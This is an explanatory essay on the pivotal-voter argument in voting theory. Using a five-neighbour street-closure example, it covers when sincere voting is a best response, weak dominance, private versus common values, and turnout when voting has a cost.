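# When Voting for Your Preferred Option Is a Best Response: The Pivotal-Voter Argument and Its Limits

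## Sincere voting, best responses and pivotal votes

A voter is *pivotal* in an election when her ballot changes the result. Under majority rule, that happens only if the other ballots split evenly or come within one vote of doing so. Game theorists who study voting base most of their reasoning about rational voters on this fact. They argue that a voter who cares only about which option wins should choose her ballot as though it were pivotal, since otherwise it doesn't affect the result. This reasoning can lead her to vote for the option she prefers, to vote for a different one, or to abstain.

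### One vote among five

Suppose five neighbours must decide whether to close their street to cars on Sundays. Each may vote to close it, vote to keep it open, or abstain. The option with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Ann, one of the five, wants the street closed. The effect of her vote depends on how the other four vote.

If the other four split three to one for closing, Ann's vote doesn't change the result, because the final count is 4–1 or 3–2 and the street closes either way. If they split two to two, her vote decides the result. If one neighbour abstains and the other three split two to one, Ann can create a tie by voting with the minority, which changes the chance of closing by one half. The table gives the probability that the street closes for each possible lead for closing among the other four.

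| Lead for closing among the others | Ann votes to close | Ann abstains | Ann votes to keep open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| −1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| −2 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her ballot matters only in the middle rows. These are the pivotal events under majority rule with a coin toss for ties, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, list the same ones for their model of a two-candidate election:

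- the other votes tie;
- the voter's option is one vote behind;
- the voter's option is one vote ahead.

If closing leads by one vote among the other voters, it wins whether Ann supports it or abstains, so she can change the result only by voting against it.

The list of cases in which a vote matters depends on how ties are broken. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Strategic Calculus of Voting*, also analyse a rule under which the status quo wins a tie. They note that Oregon's referendums worked this way, and that in France a tied election went to the oldest candidate. If a tie meant that Ann's street stayed open, her vote to close it would change nothing when closing was one vote behind. A vote against closing when it was one vote ahead would keep the street open, whereas under the coin-toss rule it would only lead to a toss.

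### Comparing two ballots

To compare two ballots, one can ignore every situation in which they give the same result. For each situation that remains, one multiplies the probability that it arises by the change in the chance that a given option wins, and then by how much the voter would prefer that option in that situation. For Ann, the advantage of voting to close over voting to keep open is

$$\tfrac12\,p(1)\,D(1) + p(0)\,D(0) + \tfrac12\,p(-1)\,D(-1)$$

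Here $p(k)$ is the probability that closing leads by $k$ votes among the other four, and $D(k)$ is the amount by which Ann would prefer closing to keeping open if she learned that the lead was $k$. If the sum is positive, voting to close is better for Ann than voting to keep open. The advantage of voting to close over abstaining is $\tfrac12[p(0)D(0) + p(-1)D(-1)]$, which she would weigh against the trouble of voting.

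Suppose Ann expects each of the other four to vote, independently, for closing with probability 0.6. Four votes cannot produce a lead of one, so Ann's vote matters only if they tie, which has probability 6 × 0.6² × 0.4², or about 0.35. If one neighbour is away, the other three cannot tie. Closing then leads by one with probability 0.43 and trails by one with probability 0.29. In either case, Ann's choice between the two ballots changes the chance of closing by 0.5, so overall it changes that chance by 0.36, almost the same as before.

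In an electorate of millions, the probabilities of the pivotal events are usually tiny. This matters a lot for whether voting is worth the effort, but it doesn't affect which way Ann should vote if her preference is the same in every pivotal event. Dividing every term of the sum by a million doesn't change the sum's sign.

The rule assumes that voters evaluate uncertain results by their expected payoff, an assumption that Osborne (2025) acknowledges in *Models in Political Economy* is "not innocuous". In the form above, it also assumes that voters care only about which option wins. If the size of the majority affects some later decision, a vote can make a difference even when the result is not close, so the list of events in which a vote matters has to be extended.

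### Types, strategies and equilibrium

Ann was unsure how her neighbours would vote. Game theorists describe such a situation as a *Bayesian game*, in which each player knows something, called her *type*, that the others have to guess. If everyone on Ann's street with a car wants the street open and everyone without one wants it closed, a neighbour's type is whether she has a car. In Osborne's model of costly voting, a citizen's type is what it costs her to vote. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a voter's type consists of her political commitments and whatever she has learned about the candidates.

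A *belief* is the probability a voter assigns to the things she does not know, updated by Bayes's rule using what she does know. For example, Ann might believe that each neighbour has a car with probability 0.4.

A *strategy* assigns a ballot to each type a voter might be, such as "close if I have no car, keep open if I have one". Ann's strategy must cover the case in which she has a car, even though she knows she has none. Osborne explains that her neighbours do not know this, so what they expect of her depends on what she would do as either type.

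A *best response* is an action that does at least as well as any other, given the voter's beliefs about what the others do. A *Bayesian-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which the ballot of every type of every voter is a best response to the others' strategies. On Ann's street, it is an equilibrium for all five neighbours to follow the strategy "close if I have no car, keep open if I have one". Ann, who has no car, expects each of the others to vote for closing with probability 0.6, so her vote has a 0.35 chance of deciding the outcome, and she votes to close. If she had a car, her chance of deciding the outcome would be the same, and she would vote to keep the street open. When voters know everything relevant about one another, each has a single type and the equilibrium is an ordinary *Nash equilibrium*.

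Osborne interprets equilibrium as a steady state in which people have learned how each type behaves by facing the same situation many times with different partners. That interpretation suits a committee that meets every month better than a referendum held once in a generation.

An equilibrium can produce an outcome that every voter opposes. Suppose all five neighbours would rather keep the street open, but all five vote to close it. With a count of 5–0, no neighbour can change the outcome by switching, so every ballot is a best response. Osborne points out that any unanimous vote is an equilibrium when three or more people choose between two options and voting is free.

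Theorists usually exclude such cases using *weak dominance*. One ballot weakly dominates another if it is never worse for the voter, whatever the others do, and is better in at least one situation. For a neighbour who wants the street open, a vote to keep it open weakly dominates a vote to close it. The 5–0 equilibrium therefore requires people to cast ballots that can never help them and might hurt them.

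### What the other voters know

Ann wanted the street closed whether closing was ahead, behind or level. She has *private preferences* (economists say "private values"): she knows which option she prefers, and nothing her neighbours know would change her mind. If instead all five voters want whichever arrangement is safer for children, but have different evidence about which one that is, they have *common values*. A good test for telling the cases apart, from Feddersen and Pesendorfer, is whether voters hold private information "that might, if shared, cause other voters to change their preferences".

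Real electorates may contain both kinds of voter, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model allows for both. In the model, the merits of the choice depend on an unknown fact, called the state of the world. A *partisan* prefers the same candidate in every state, while an *independent* prefers a different candidate in each of the two states.

Suppose two of Ann's neighbours are partisans for closing. The other two are independents who have read the traffic survey and know which option is safer. Ann is an independent who has not read it, and she thinks closing is safer with probability 0.7. If closing is safer, the others vote for it 4–0 and her vote cannot change the result. If keeping the street open is safer, they split 2–2 and she decides. She is therefore pivotal only when keeping the street open is safer.

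The rule for comparing ballots handles this by treating each state separately. Let $q$ be Ann's probability that closing is safer. Let $P_C$ be her weighted chance of being pivotal when closing is safer, and $P_O$ her weighted chance when keeping the street open is safer. The weighting counts a tie fully and a one-vote lead either way as half. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the advantage of voting to close is $qP_C - (1-q)P_O$, the form used in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's paper. For Ann it is 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.3, so she should vote to keep the street open, although she thinks this is probably the worse option.

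*Sincere voting* means voting for the option a voter would choose if deciding alone, with only their own preferences and information. Ann's sincere vote is to close the street. *Strategic voting* means casting the ballot that does best given what the voter expects others to do, which here means voting to keep the street open. In everyday political talk, a "strategic" or "tactical" vote is nearly always a vote for something other than the voter's favourite. In game theory, a strategic vote may also be the sincere one, as it was when Ann simply disliked cars.

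*Informative voting* means voting for the option that one's *signal* favours, where a signal is a piece of private evidence about which option is better that is right more often than not. Suppose nobody has read a survey, and Ann starts out 90 per cent sure that closing the street is safer. She watches the traffic for an hour, a method that gives the right answer seven times in ten, and her observations favour keeping the street open. By Bayes's rule, her confidence in closing falls to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent. An informative vote would now be to keep the street open, but a sincere vote would still be to close it. If she had started at even odds, the two votes would have been the same, because she would have ended up believing whatever the signal indicated.

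The literature often uses "sincere" and "informative" voting interchangeably. The usual setting is the Condorcet jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), say that proofs of the theorem assume people vote "sincerely". In *Committee Decisions*, a later paper on the same theorem, the assumption is that jurors vote "informatively", and the abstract of *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* uses "sincere/informative" as a single term. This is harmless when the prior is weak, because the two kinds of voting coincide. But when the prior is strong, a proof that informative voting is not an equilibrium doesn't settle whether sincere voting is one.

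### From Downs to the 1990s

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, did much to shape the economic study of the individual voter. In his two-party system, a citizen estimates how well off she would be under each party and votes for the one that would leave her better off, or abstains if there is no difference. She does not consider how others will vote. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that DBx (2017) reproduces on the blog Cafe Hayek, Downs observes that a single vote is "lost in a sea of other votes", so a citizen who can hardly affect the result has little reason to put effort into becoming well informed. Farquharson (1969), in *Theory of Voting*, applied game theory to voting procedures. Using only the order in which voters rank the options, he studied "sophisticated" voting, in which people depart from a direct expression of their preferences.

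Neither approach settled how likely a voter is to be pivotal. That chance depends on how many others vote, and their decisions depend on the same chance, a circularity Downs had called a "maze of conjectural variation". John Ledyard, in 1981, and then Palfrey and Rosenthal solved for turnout and the probability of being decisive together. Ledyard's voters know only the distribution from which other people's preferences come, whereas Palfrey and Rosenthal's face an opposing camp of known size. Palfrey and Rosenthal found "a logical fallacy" in the older argument, which assumed that everyone votes, computed a minuscule chance of mattering, and concluded that nobody should vote. If nobody else voted, a single ballot would decide the election. In their sequel, *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty* (1985), voters are unsure of one another's preferences and voting costs, and only people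 with negligible or negative costs turn out in a large electorate.

In these models, anyone who votes backs the side she prefers. According to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, Palfrey and Rosenthal held in 1985 that uncertainty about what the alternatives would bring "is of no consequence" for how people vote, because each voter backs the candidate with the better expected outcome. Two 1996 papers showed that this can fail when voters have private evidence on a question they all care about. Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting by everyone need not be an equilibrium, even when all voters want the better option to win. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that poorly informed voters may do strictly better by abstaining, even when voting costs them nothing.

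## Two options, known preferences and free voting

Suppose Ann knows that she wants her street closed on Sundays, voting is free, and she cares only about whether the street closes. Then no other vote can serve her better than a vote for closing, however her neighbours vote and whatever she believes about them. Osborne proves this by listing a voter's payoff from each ballot for every possible lead among the other votes.

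### The payoff table

Closing the street is worth $v > 0$ more to Ann than keeping it open. Her payoff is $v$ if the street closes, 0 if it stays open, and $v/2$ if a coin toss decides. Each column below is a possible lead for closing among the other voters, and the last two rows give the difference that voting to close makes.

| Lead for closing among the others | 2 or more | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 or less |
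|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann votes to close | $v$ | $v$ | $v$ | $v/2$ | 0 |
| Ann abstains | $v$ | $v$ | $v/2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Ann votes to keep open | $v$ | $v/2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain over abstaining | 0 | 0 | $v/2$ | $v/2$ | 0 |
| Gain over voting to keep open | 0 | $v/2$ | $v$ | $v/2$ | 0 |

The first three rows are the chances of closing from the earlier table, multiplied by $v$. When closing is one vote ahead, abstaining is as good for Ann as voting to close, and when it is one vote behind, abstaining is as bad as voting to keep the street open. The largest gain comes at a tie, where voting to close is worth $v$ more to her than voting to keep the street open and $v/2$ more than abstaining.

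No entry in the last two rows is negative, and both are positive at a tie, which is always possible because the others might all abstain. Voting to close therefore weakly dominates Ann's other two ballots. Swapping the options in the table proves the same result for a neighbour who wants the street open. In Osborne's proof, the strict advantage over the opposite vote comes from the two one-vote leads, but the gain at a tie is twice as large, and when exactly four others vote, only a tie produces a gain.

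The summary of the published chapter in *Voting with two alternatives* (Osborne, 2025) calls voting for the favoured option "a dominant strategy", without "weakly". The omission matters later, because in the outer columns Ann is indifferent between voting sincerely and not.

The argument barely uses probability. It assumes only that Ann prefers winning to a coin toss and a coin toss to losing, and it even covers voters who do not maximise expected payoffs. Osborne, for example, studies people who choose the ballot that minimises the largest regret they might feel once they learn how the others voted. Voting to close gives Ann the best available payoff in every column, so she could never regret it.

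Osborne's corollary is that, when voting is free, the Nash equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy are exactly those in which everyone who has a preference votes for the option she prefers. People who are indifferent may do anything, because their payoff is the same whatever the outcome.

### What the vote is worth

The rule for comparing two ballots becomes simpler here, because closing is worth $v$ to Ann at every lead. Her expected gain from voting to close over voting to keep the street open is

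$$v\left[p(0) + \tfrac12\,p(1) + \tfrac12\,p(-1)\right]$$

As before, $p(k)$ is the probability that closing leads by $k$ votes among the other voters. The expression in brackets is her probability of being pivotal, with one-vote leads counted at half, so the gain is the value of winning times that probability.

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, separately calculate the probability that one more vote for candidate A would change the result and the probability that one more vote for B would. Switching a ballot from B to A removes a vote from B and adds one to A, so the probability of being pivotal in the formula above is the sum of the two.

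Ann's beliefs enter the formula only through the probability $p$, which cannot be negative, so they can make the gain large, small or zero, but not a loss. The next table shows how much the gain can vary. It assumes that every other voter turns out and backs closing independently with the same probability, and that closing is worth 100 to Ann.

| Other voters | Chance that each backs closing | Chance of a tie | Gain over the opposite vote |
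|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 37.50 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3456 | 34.56 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.0486 | 4.86 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.080 | 7.96 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.000013 | 0.0013 |

Suppose Ann thinks each of a hundred other voters is equally likely to vote for or against closing, when in fact each backs closing with probability 0.7. She overestimates the value of her vote by a factor of about 6,000. She still casts the right ballot, and would cast the same one if she underestimated its value instead.

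Voting for one's preferred option is also a best response when preferences are correlated. Suppose Ann's street is equally likely to be one where each resident wants it closed with probability 0.8 or one where that probability is 0.5. Ann wants it closed, so by Bayes's rule she gives the first kind of street a probability of 0.62, and her chance of facing a tie among four neighbours is 0.24. A neighbour who wants the street open thinks the first kind is less likely and puts the chance of a tie at 0.31. The two disagree about how likely a vote is to decide the outcome, but each gains by voting for what she wants, because learning the others' preferences would not change her own.

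In a large electorate, correlation can greatly change the size of the gain. If each of 10,000 other voters independently backs closing with probability 0.48, the chance of a tie is about one in 380,000. Suppose instead that the share who want closing is uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution centred on 48 per cent and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Osborne shows that the chance of a tie is then roughly the density of this distribution at one half, divided by the number of voters. This is about one in 1,850, or about 200 times the chance when votes are independent.

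### When no vote matters

If Ann is certain that the others are not within one vote of a tie, her gain is exactly zero and all three ballots are best responses. Voting to close is still one of them, so sincere voting is a best response to anything the others might do. But it is not the only best response in this case, which is why the 5–0 vote to close a street that everyone wants open is an equilibrium.

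There are many such equilibria. One voter can shift the lead by at most two, so any set of ballots in which an option leads by three or more is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the voters prefer. For smaller leads, suppose nobody is indifferent. If closing the street leads by two, everyone who voted to close it must want it closed, since a voter who wanted it open could force a tie by switching. If closing leads by one, the same condition holds, and nobody who abstained can want the street open. A tie is an equilibrium only if everyone votes for the option she prefers.

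In all but the smallest groups, most combinations of ballots give one option a lead of three or more. When 101 people each vote for one of the two options, about 84 per cent of the possible combinations do so, and with 10,001 people over 98 per cent do. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) notes that under plurality rule with any number of options, almost every combination of ballots is an equilibrium, and every option wins in some equilibrium, even an option that every voter likes least.

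By Osborne's corollary, ruling out weakly dominated ballots eliminates all of these equilibria except those in which everyone votes sincerely. Osborne's justification is that Nash equilibrium assumes nobody departs from their planned vote, so it leaves out the risk that a vote for the wrong option might count. If each of Ann's four neighbours fills in the ballot wrongly one time in a hundred, a planned 4–0 vote among them becomes a tie with probability 0.0006. Even with errors this rare, a neighbour who wants the street open does strictly worse by voting to close it.

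Osborne says in the preface to the book that he is wary of such refinements, because considering only some of a model's equilibria may hide others with different properties. This concern matters less here than in most games, because the discarded equilibria rely on voters casting ballots that cannot help them.

Uncertainty about turnout removes the bad equilibria without any such restriction. In Krishna and Morgan's model, nobody knows how many people are eligible to vote, and one of their proofs relies on the chance that a voter is the only one to vote. Game theorists often model such uncertainty as a Poisson game, in which the number of players follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts such as hourly calls to a switchboard. According to *Poisson voting games under proportional rule*, every player in such a game faces the same environment, which is not true when the number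 of players is fixed.

Suppose the number of other voters follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four, and all of them intend to vote to close the street. A resident who wants it open will be the only voter with probability 0.018, and will face exactly one other with probability 0.073. Voting to keep it open rather than close it therefore raises her expected payoff by 0.018 + ½ × 0.073, or about 0.055, times the value she puts on winning. Everyone else who wants the street open has the same incentive, so a unanimous vote to close is not an equilibrium. Since there is always some chance of being the only voter, sincere voting is the only equilibrium. With an average of 10,000 voters, that chance has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. The proof still holds, but it is hard to believe that such a small probability influences anyone's vote, so the argument from weak dominance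 is more persuasive for large elections.

### Other thresholds

The proof also works for thresholds other than one half. Suppose a proposal passes if at least $m$ people vote yes. Another yes vote matters only when exactly $m - 1$ others vote yes, and then it passes the proposal. So a supporter should vote yes, while an opponent can either vote no or abstain, with the same effect.

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) uses the example of nine people voting under a two-thirds rule, which requires six votes. If each of the other eight is in favour with probability 0.6, a voter is pivotal with probability 0.28, compared with 0.23 under simple majority. Her vote is more likely to be decisive under the higher threshold because that threshold is closer to the support she expects. Sincere voting also remains weakly dominant when some people's votes carry more weight, as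 at a shareholders' meeting. Nakada and colleagues prove this for weighted majority rules that never produce a tie.

Mistaken beliefs can still cause harm when people choose the voting rule. In another of Nakada and colleagues' examples, some people want an amendment and believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them, while the rest oppose it and believe that more than two-thirds oppose it too. Everyone is happy to adopt a two-thirds rule because each side expects to win under it, but at least one side is wrong.

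The result can fail when the threshold depends on turnout. Suppose Ann's street closes if more residents vote to close it than to keep it open and at least three of the five take part. Two neighbours vote to close it and two abstain. If the fifth, who wants the street open, votes to keep it open, she completes the quorum and the street closes 2–1. If she abstains, it stays open. Voting to keep it open is still never worse for her than voting to close it, but it can be worse than abstaining.

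Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, identify all the rules for choosing between two options that treat voters alike and make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting her preference, whatever the others report. These are the rules under which an option's chance of winning depends only on how many people support it and never falls when that number rises.

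The proof changes one voter's report at a time. If a strong preference for B gave B a better chance than a mild one, everyone with a mild preference for B would claim a strong one, so the two reports must have the same effect. Applying this to each voter in turn shows that B's chance can depend only on the number of voters on each side. An extra supporter also cannot lower B's chance, because she would then do better to pose as an opponent. Majority rule, every supermajority rule, and picking one ballot at random and following it all meet these conditions. With three or more options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost no rules remove the incentive to misreport.

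### What majority rule leaves out

None of these rules takes into account how strongly people prefer an option. Krishna and Morgan describe an electorate in which 51 per cent slightly prefer A and 49 per cent strongly prefer B. If everyone votes, A wins, although B would do more good in total. Asking people how strong their preferences are would not help because, by Schmitz and Tröger's argument, those with mild preferences would exaggerate.

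Schmitz and Tröger compare the rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy by the payoff a person expects before she knows her preferences. They assume that people are alike at that stage and that each option is equally likely to be liked with any given intensity. They find that majority rule is the best of these rules whenever preferences are *affiliated*, which roughly means that the more one person likes an option, the more likely it is that others like it too. Independent preferences are a special case, and for those majority rule is best even when the comparison includes rules under which honesty is only a best response to the honesty of others.

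The reason is easiest to see when preferences are independent. No honest rule can then give a person a better chance of getting her way on the issues she cares about most, so honest rules differ only in how often she gets her way overall. Nakada and colleagues trace this measure to the political scientist Douglas Rae, who used it in 1969. Majority rule always satisfies as many people as possible. On a street of five residents, each equally likely to want either option, a resident gets her way 69 per cent of the time under majority rule, 60 per cent if one ballot is picked at random, and 53 per cent if unanimous votes are followed and a coin toss settles the rest.

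Majority rule can choose the option with the lower total payoff when minorities tend to care more. In an example of Schmitz and Tröger's, three people face one of two equally likely situations. In the first, almost everyone mildly dislikes option B, at a payoff of −1, and most of the few who like it value it at 3. In the second, the signs are reversed. If only one of the three supports B, they are almost certainly in the first situation, and B brings a total of about 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so B should win. By the same reasoning, B should lose if two support it. But a dominant-strategy rule cannot let B win with one supporter and lose with two, and the best such rule tosses a coin unless all three agree.

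A stranger rule, under which B wins if an odd number of people vote for it, does better still in this example. A voter then gets what she wants by voting honestly whenever the other two agree with each other, which she thinks is at least as likely as not. Honest voting is therefore a best response, but only given that belief. If she expected the other two to disagree, she should vote against her own preference. Schmitz and Tröger describe the rule as "rather fragile". Under a dominant-strategy rule, honest voting is a best response whatever she believes about the others.

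If one option is the status quo and its supporters have more at stake, the best threshold is above one half. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, restate the rule for independent preferences, under which a reform should pass when the share in favour exceeds L/(L + G), where L is the average loss of an opponent and G is the average gain of a supporter. If opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain, the reform should need more than two-thirds of the vote.

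They also show that when people differ in advance, a rule that uses reported intensities can do better than any rule that only counts votes. In their example, two members of a group nearly always stand to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, while the third member stands to gain or lose 1. The best rule that only counts votes requires unanimity and yields an expected total of about 2.6. A rule that uses reported intensities, and also adopts the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, yields about 5. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under that rule, but only if everyone knows exactly how likely each payoff is. Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy rules out such schemes.

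### What the proof assumes

Each assumption behind the dominance proof does identifiable work in Ann's payoff table.

- There are two options. A ballot cast for anything other than closing can therefore only help the one alternative. With a third option on the ballot, Ann might also have to think about which rival to stop.
- Ann's preference is known to her and does not depend on how the others vote, so $v$ is positive in every column. If her neighbours had evidence that she lacked, as in the example of the traffic survey, $v$ could be negative exactly where her vote counts.
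- Only the winner matters. That is why the gain is zero in the outer columns. If the council would hold a second vote after a narrow result, those columns would count too. So would a wish to be seen supporting a cause, since Ann would then care about the ballot itself.
- The ballot is free. A cost lowers Ann's payoff in both of the rows in which she votes, and in the outer columns abstaining becomes the better choice. Voting to close still beats voting to keep the street open, because both cost the same.
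- Ann's vote does not influence anyone else's. Comparing two ballots within a column holds the other votes fixed, which suits a secret ballot better than a show of hands. If Ann raises her hand first and three of her four neighbours dislike her enough to vote against whatever she supports, the street closes only if she votes to keep it open.

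## The same election when voting has a cost

Suppose that to vote, Ann has to give up an evening at home and go to the town hall. The evening is worth $c$ to her, whichever way she votes. She would still never vote to keep the street open, because by staying at home she keeps her evening and cannot help the side she opposes. Everyone who turns out therefore still votes sincerely. Who turns out depends on the cost of voting and on what people believe about each other.

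### When voting is worth the cost

Ann should vote if the cost is below her expected gain over abstaining, which follows from the payoff table:

$$c < vP, \qquad P = \tfrac12\,[\,p(0) + p(-1)\,]$$

Here $P$ is the amount by which her vote raises closing's chance of winning.

If closing is worth 100 to Ann and each of four neighbours votes to close with probability 0.6, she should vote if the evening costs her less than about 17. With a hundred others who are equally likely to vote either way, the limit falls to about 4. If each of the hundred votes to close with probability 0.7, it is below 0.001. When voting was free, Ann could mistake a probability of 0.7 for 0.5 and still cast the right ballot. If the evening costs her 1, the same mistake leads her to vote for an expected gain of less than 0.001.

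Krishna and Morgan work out what happens when everyone reasons this way. In their model, each person supports A with a known probability and B otherwise, and privately knows how much she cares about the outcome and what voting would cost her. In equilibrium, each person votes if her cost is below her threshold, and the thresholds are based on the chances of being pivotal that the resulting turnout produces. Turnout cannot be zero, because if nobody else voted, one vote would turn a coin toss into a certain win. Some people will also abstain, because their costs are as high as the most that anyone stands to gain.

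In their numerical example, the size of the electorate follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, and each person supports A with probability two-thirds. Winning is worth 1/3 to a supporter of A and 1 to a supporter of B, and voting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1/3. Solving the model's equations gives the first two rows below. The last two rows change only the value of winning, which becomes 1 for everybody.

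| Group | Value of winning | Rise in winning chance from one vote | Turnout | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters | 1/3 | 0.096 | 9.6% | 6.4 |
| B's supporters | 1 | 0.084 | 25% | 8.4 |
| A's supporters, equal stakes | 1 | 0.054 | 16% | 10.8 |
| B's supporters, equal stakes | 1 | 0.068 | 20% | 6.8 |

With unequal stakes, B wins about 70 per cent of the time, although A has twice as many supporters.

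### The underdog effect

A tie among the other votes makes an extra vote equally useful to either side, so any difference in value between a vote for A and a vote for B comes from the near-ties. A vote for A also matters when A is one vote behind, and a vote for B also matters when A is one vote ahead. Results of 6–7 and 7–6, with A's total first, involve the same number of voters and differ by a single ballot, cast for B in the first and for A in the second. If people are more likely to vote for B than for A, 6–7 is more likely than 7–6 by the same ratio, and this holds for every such pair of results. A vote for the side with fewer expected votes is therefore more likely to be pivotal, which Krishna and Morgan call "a kind of 'underdog effect'".

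The underdog is the side with fewer expected votes, even if it has more supporters. In the example with unequal stakes, A is the underdog. A vote for A is slightly more likely to be pivotal than a vote for B, but B's supporters still turn out at more than twice the rate because they have three times as much at stake. With equal stakes, the whole difference in turnout comes from the underdog effect. It narrows A's lead without reversing it, and A wins about 83 per cent of the time, compared with almost always if everyone voted.

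### Why turnout collapses in large electorates

The next table keeps the equal stakes and the same range of costs, and makes the electorate larger.

| Average electorate | Voters if support is even | Turnout | Voters if two-thirds support A | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 24% | 18 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 520 | 5.2% | 97 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 11,300 | 1.1% | 225 | 0.02% |

When support is even, the chance that one vote decides the result falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people voting. A thousandfold increase in the electorate then cuts the turnout rate to a tenth of its earlier level. When one side is clearly larger, the chance falls exponentially with the number of votes, so people have a reason to vote only if turnout is tiny. Krishna and Morgan prove that in general the turnout rate tends to zero while the number of voters grows without limit. If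 a fixed share of a growing electorate voted, the chance of being pivotal would vanish and they would stay at home. If the number of voters stopped growing, the chance would stay well above zero and more people would want to vote.

Real turnout is very different. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, put turnout in US presidential elections over the past 90 years at around 52 to 62 per cent. This gap is called the *turnout paradox*, or paradox of voting, which theorists trace to Downs. It concerns whether people vote, and by itself is not evidence that those who do vote choose the wrong ballot.

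### Too many voters or too few

Ann's threshold includes her own gain from winning but not her vote's effect on anyone else. Tilman Börgers argued in 2004 that this effect is harmful, so too many people vote. In his model, each person is equally likely to support either side. Krasa and Polborn (2009), in *Is mandatory voting better than voluntary voting?*, explain the harm through the cases in which a vote for A is pivotal. If it breaks a 4–4 tie, the gains and losses of the other eight voters cancel out. If it turns 4–5 into 5–5, four supporters of A each gain half the value of winning and five supporters of B each lose half, for a net loss of half the value of winning. Nonvoters divide evenly on average, so their gains and losses cancel too. In this model, voluntary voting is better than compulsory voting, which increases the excess turnout.

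Krasa and Polborn reply that an even split is a special case. In the example above with equal stakes, about 56 supporters of A and 27 supporters of B stay at home. A pivotal vote for A therefore benefits the absentees by about 15 in total, while the voters lose at most one half. A pivotal vote for B does the reverse, but a fine for not voting would bring out more supporters of A, because more of them stay at home. Krasa and Polborn conclude that in a large electorate, encouraging people to vote almost always raises total welfare. They calculate an example with 20 citizens whose costs range from 0.01 to 0.05 of the value of winning. Everyone votes without a subsidy until one side's expected share reaches about 60 per cent. Just above that share a subsidy does slight harm, and at higher shares it does good. They cite Australia, which made voting compulsory in 1924 after turnout fell below 60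 per cent. A fine of 15 dollars now keeps turnout above 90 per cent.

Their result for large electorates depends on the lowest cost of voting being above zero. Suppose nearly everyone prefers A and nobody can vote for less than 0.01. People vote only if a vote raises A's chance of winning by at least 0.01, so B must keep about a one per cent chance of winning, however many people would be worse off if B won. A subsidy of 0.01 would remove that risk at little cost. In Krishna and Morgan's model, some people can vote for almost nothing, and the risk disappears without a subsidy. In the table's electorate of a million, with two-thirds supporting A, the 225 people who vote elect A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so making everyone else vote would take up many people's time and barely change A's chance of winning.

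Krishna and Morgan also let stakes differ, which gives turnout a use that Krasa and Polborn's model leaves out. When costs are spread evenly upwards from zero, the ratio of expected votes is

$$\frac{q_A}{q_B} = \frac{\lambda v_A}{(1-\lambda) v_B} \times \frac{P_A}{P_B}$$

The probabilities that a random person votes for A or for B are $q_A$ and $q_B$, and $\lambda$ is the share who support A. The average stakes of each side's supporters are $v_A$ and $v_B$, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the amounts by which one vote raises its side's chance of winning. Suppose A's supporters have more at stake in total, but B has more expected votes. Then the first fraction on the right is above one, and so is the second, by the underdog effect. But the left side is below one, which is a contradiction. So the side with more at stake always has more expected votes, and in a large election it wins with near certainty.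 For example, if 90 per cent mildly prefer A and the other 10 per cent prefer B more than nine times as strongly, B is almost certain to win.

The honest rules for free voting cannot take account of how strongly people feel. When voting has a cost, the outcome reflects strength of feeling because people with little at stake stay at home. Compulsory voting would lose that information. The two sides' stakes count equally only under simple majority. If A needs two-thirds of the vote, A needs twice as many votes as B, but the stakes of B's supporters count four times as much as those of A's supporters. This is because the higher threshold also makes each vote for B more likely to be pivotal, so more of B's supporters turn out.

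Both sides of this dispute assume that costs are distributed alike among the supporters of A and B. But Krasa and Polborn mention a 1999 result of Colin Campbell's that if one side's supporters find it easier to vote, that side almost certainly wins a large election, whatever the majority wants. Turnout would then partly reflect who has time to vote. The models also use the chance of being pivotal to explain who votes, and Kaplow and Kominers (2020) point out in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* that this is hard to reconcile with Downs's paradox. The models' welfare conclusions are therefore more convincing for a residents' association than for a national election.

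### Turnout in the laboratory

In *The Paradox of Voter Participation?*, Levine and Palfrey (2007) tested the threshold model with electorates of 3, 9, 27 and 51 people. In "toss-up" elections one side had one more member than the other, and in "landslide" elections it had twice as many. Each subject could vote for her own side or abstain. She received 105 points if her side won, 55 if it tied and 5 if it lost. She also received a bonus of between 0 and 55 points if she abstained, so her cost of voting was the loss of this bonus. Only she knew its size.

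As predicted, turnout was lower in larger electorates, higher when the sides were nearly equal, and higher on the smaller side. But overall turnout was lower than predicted in small electorates and higher than predicted in large ones.

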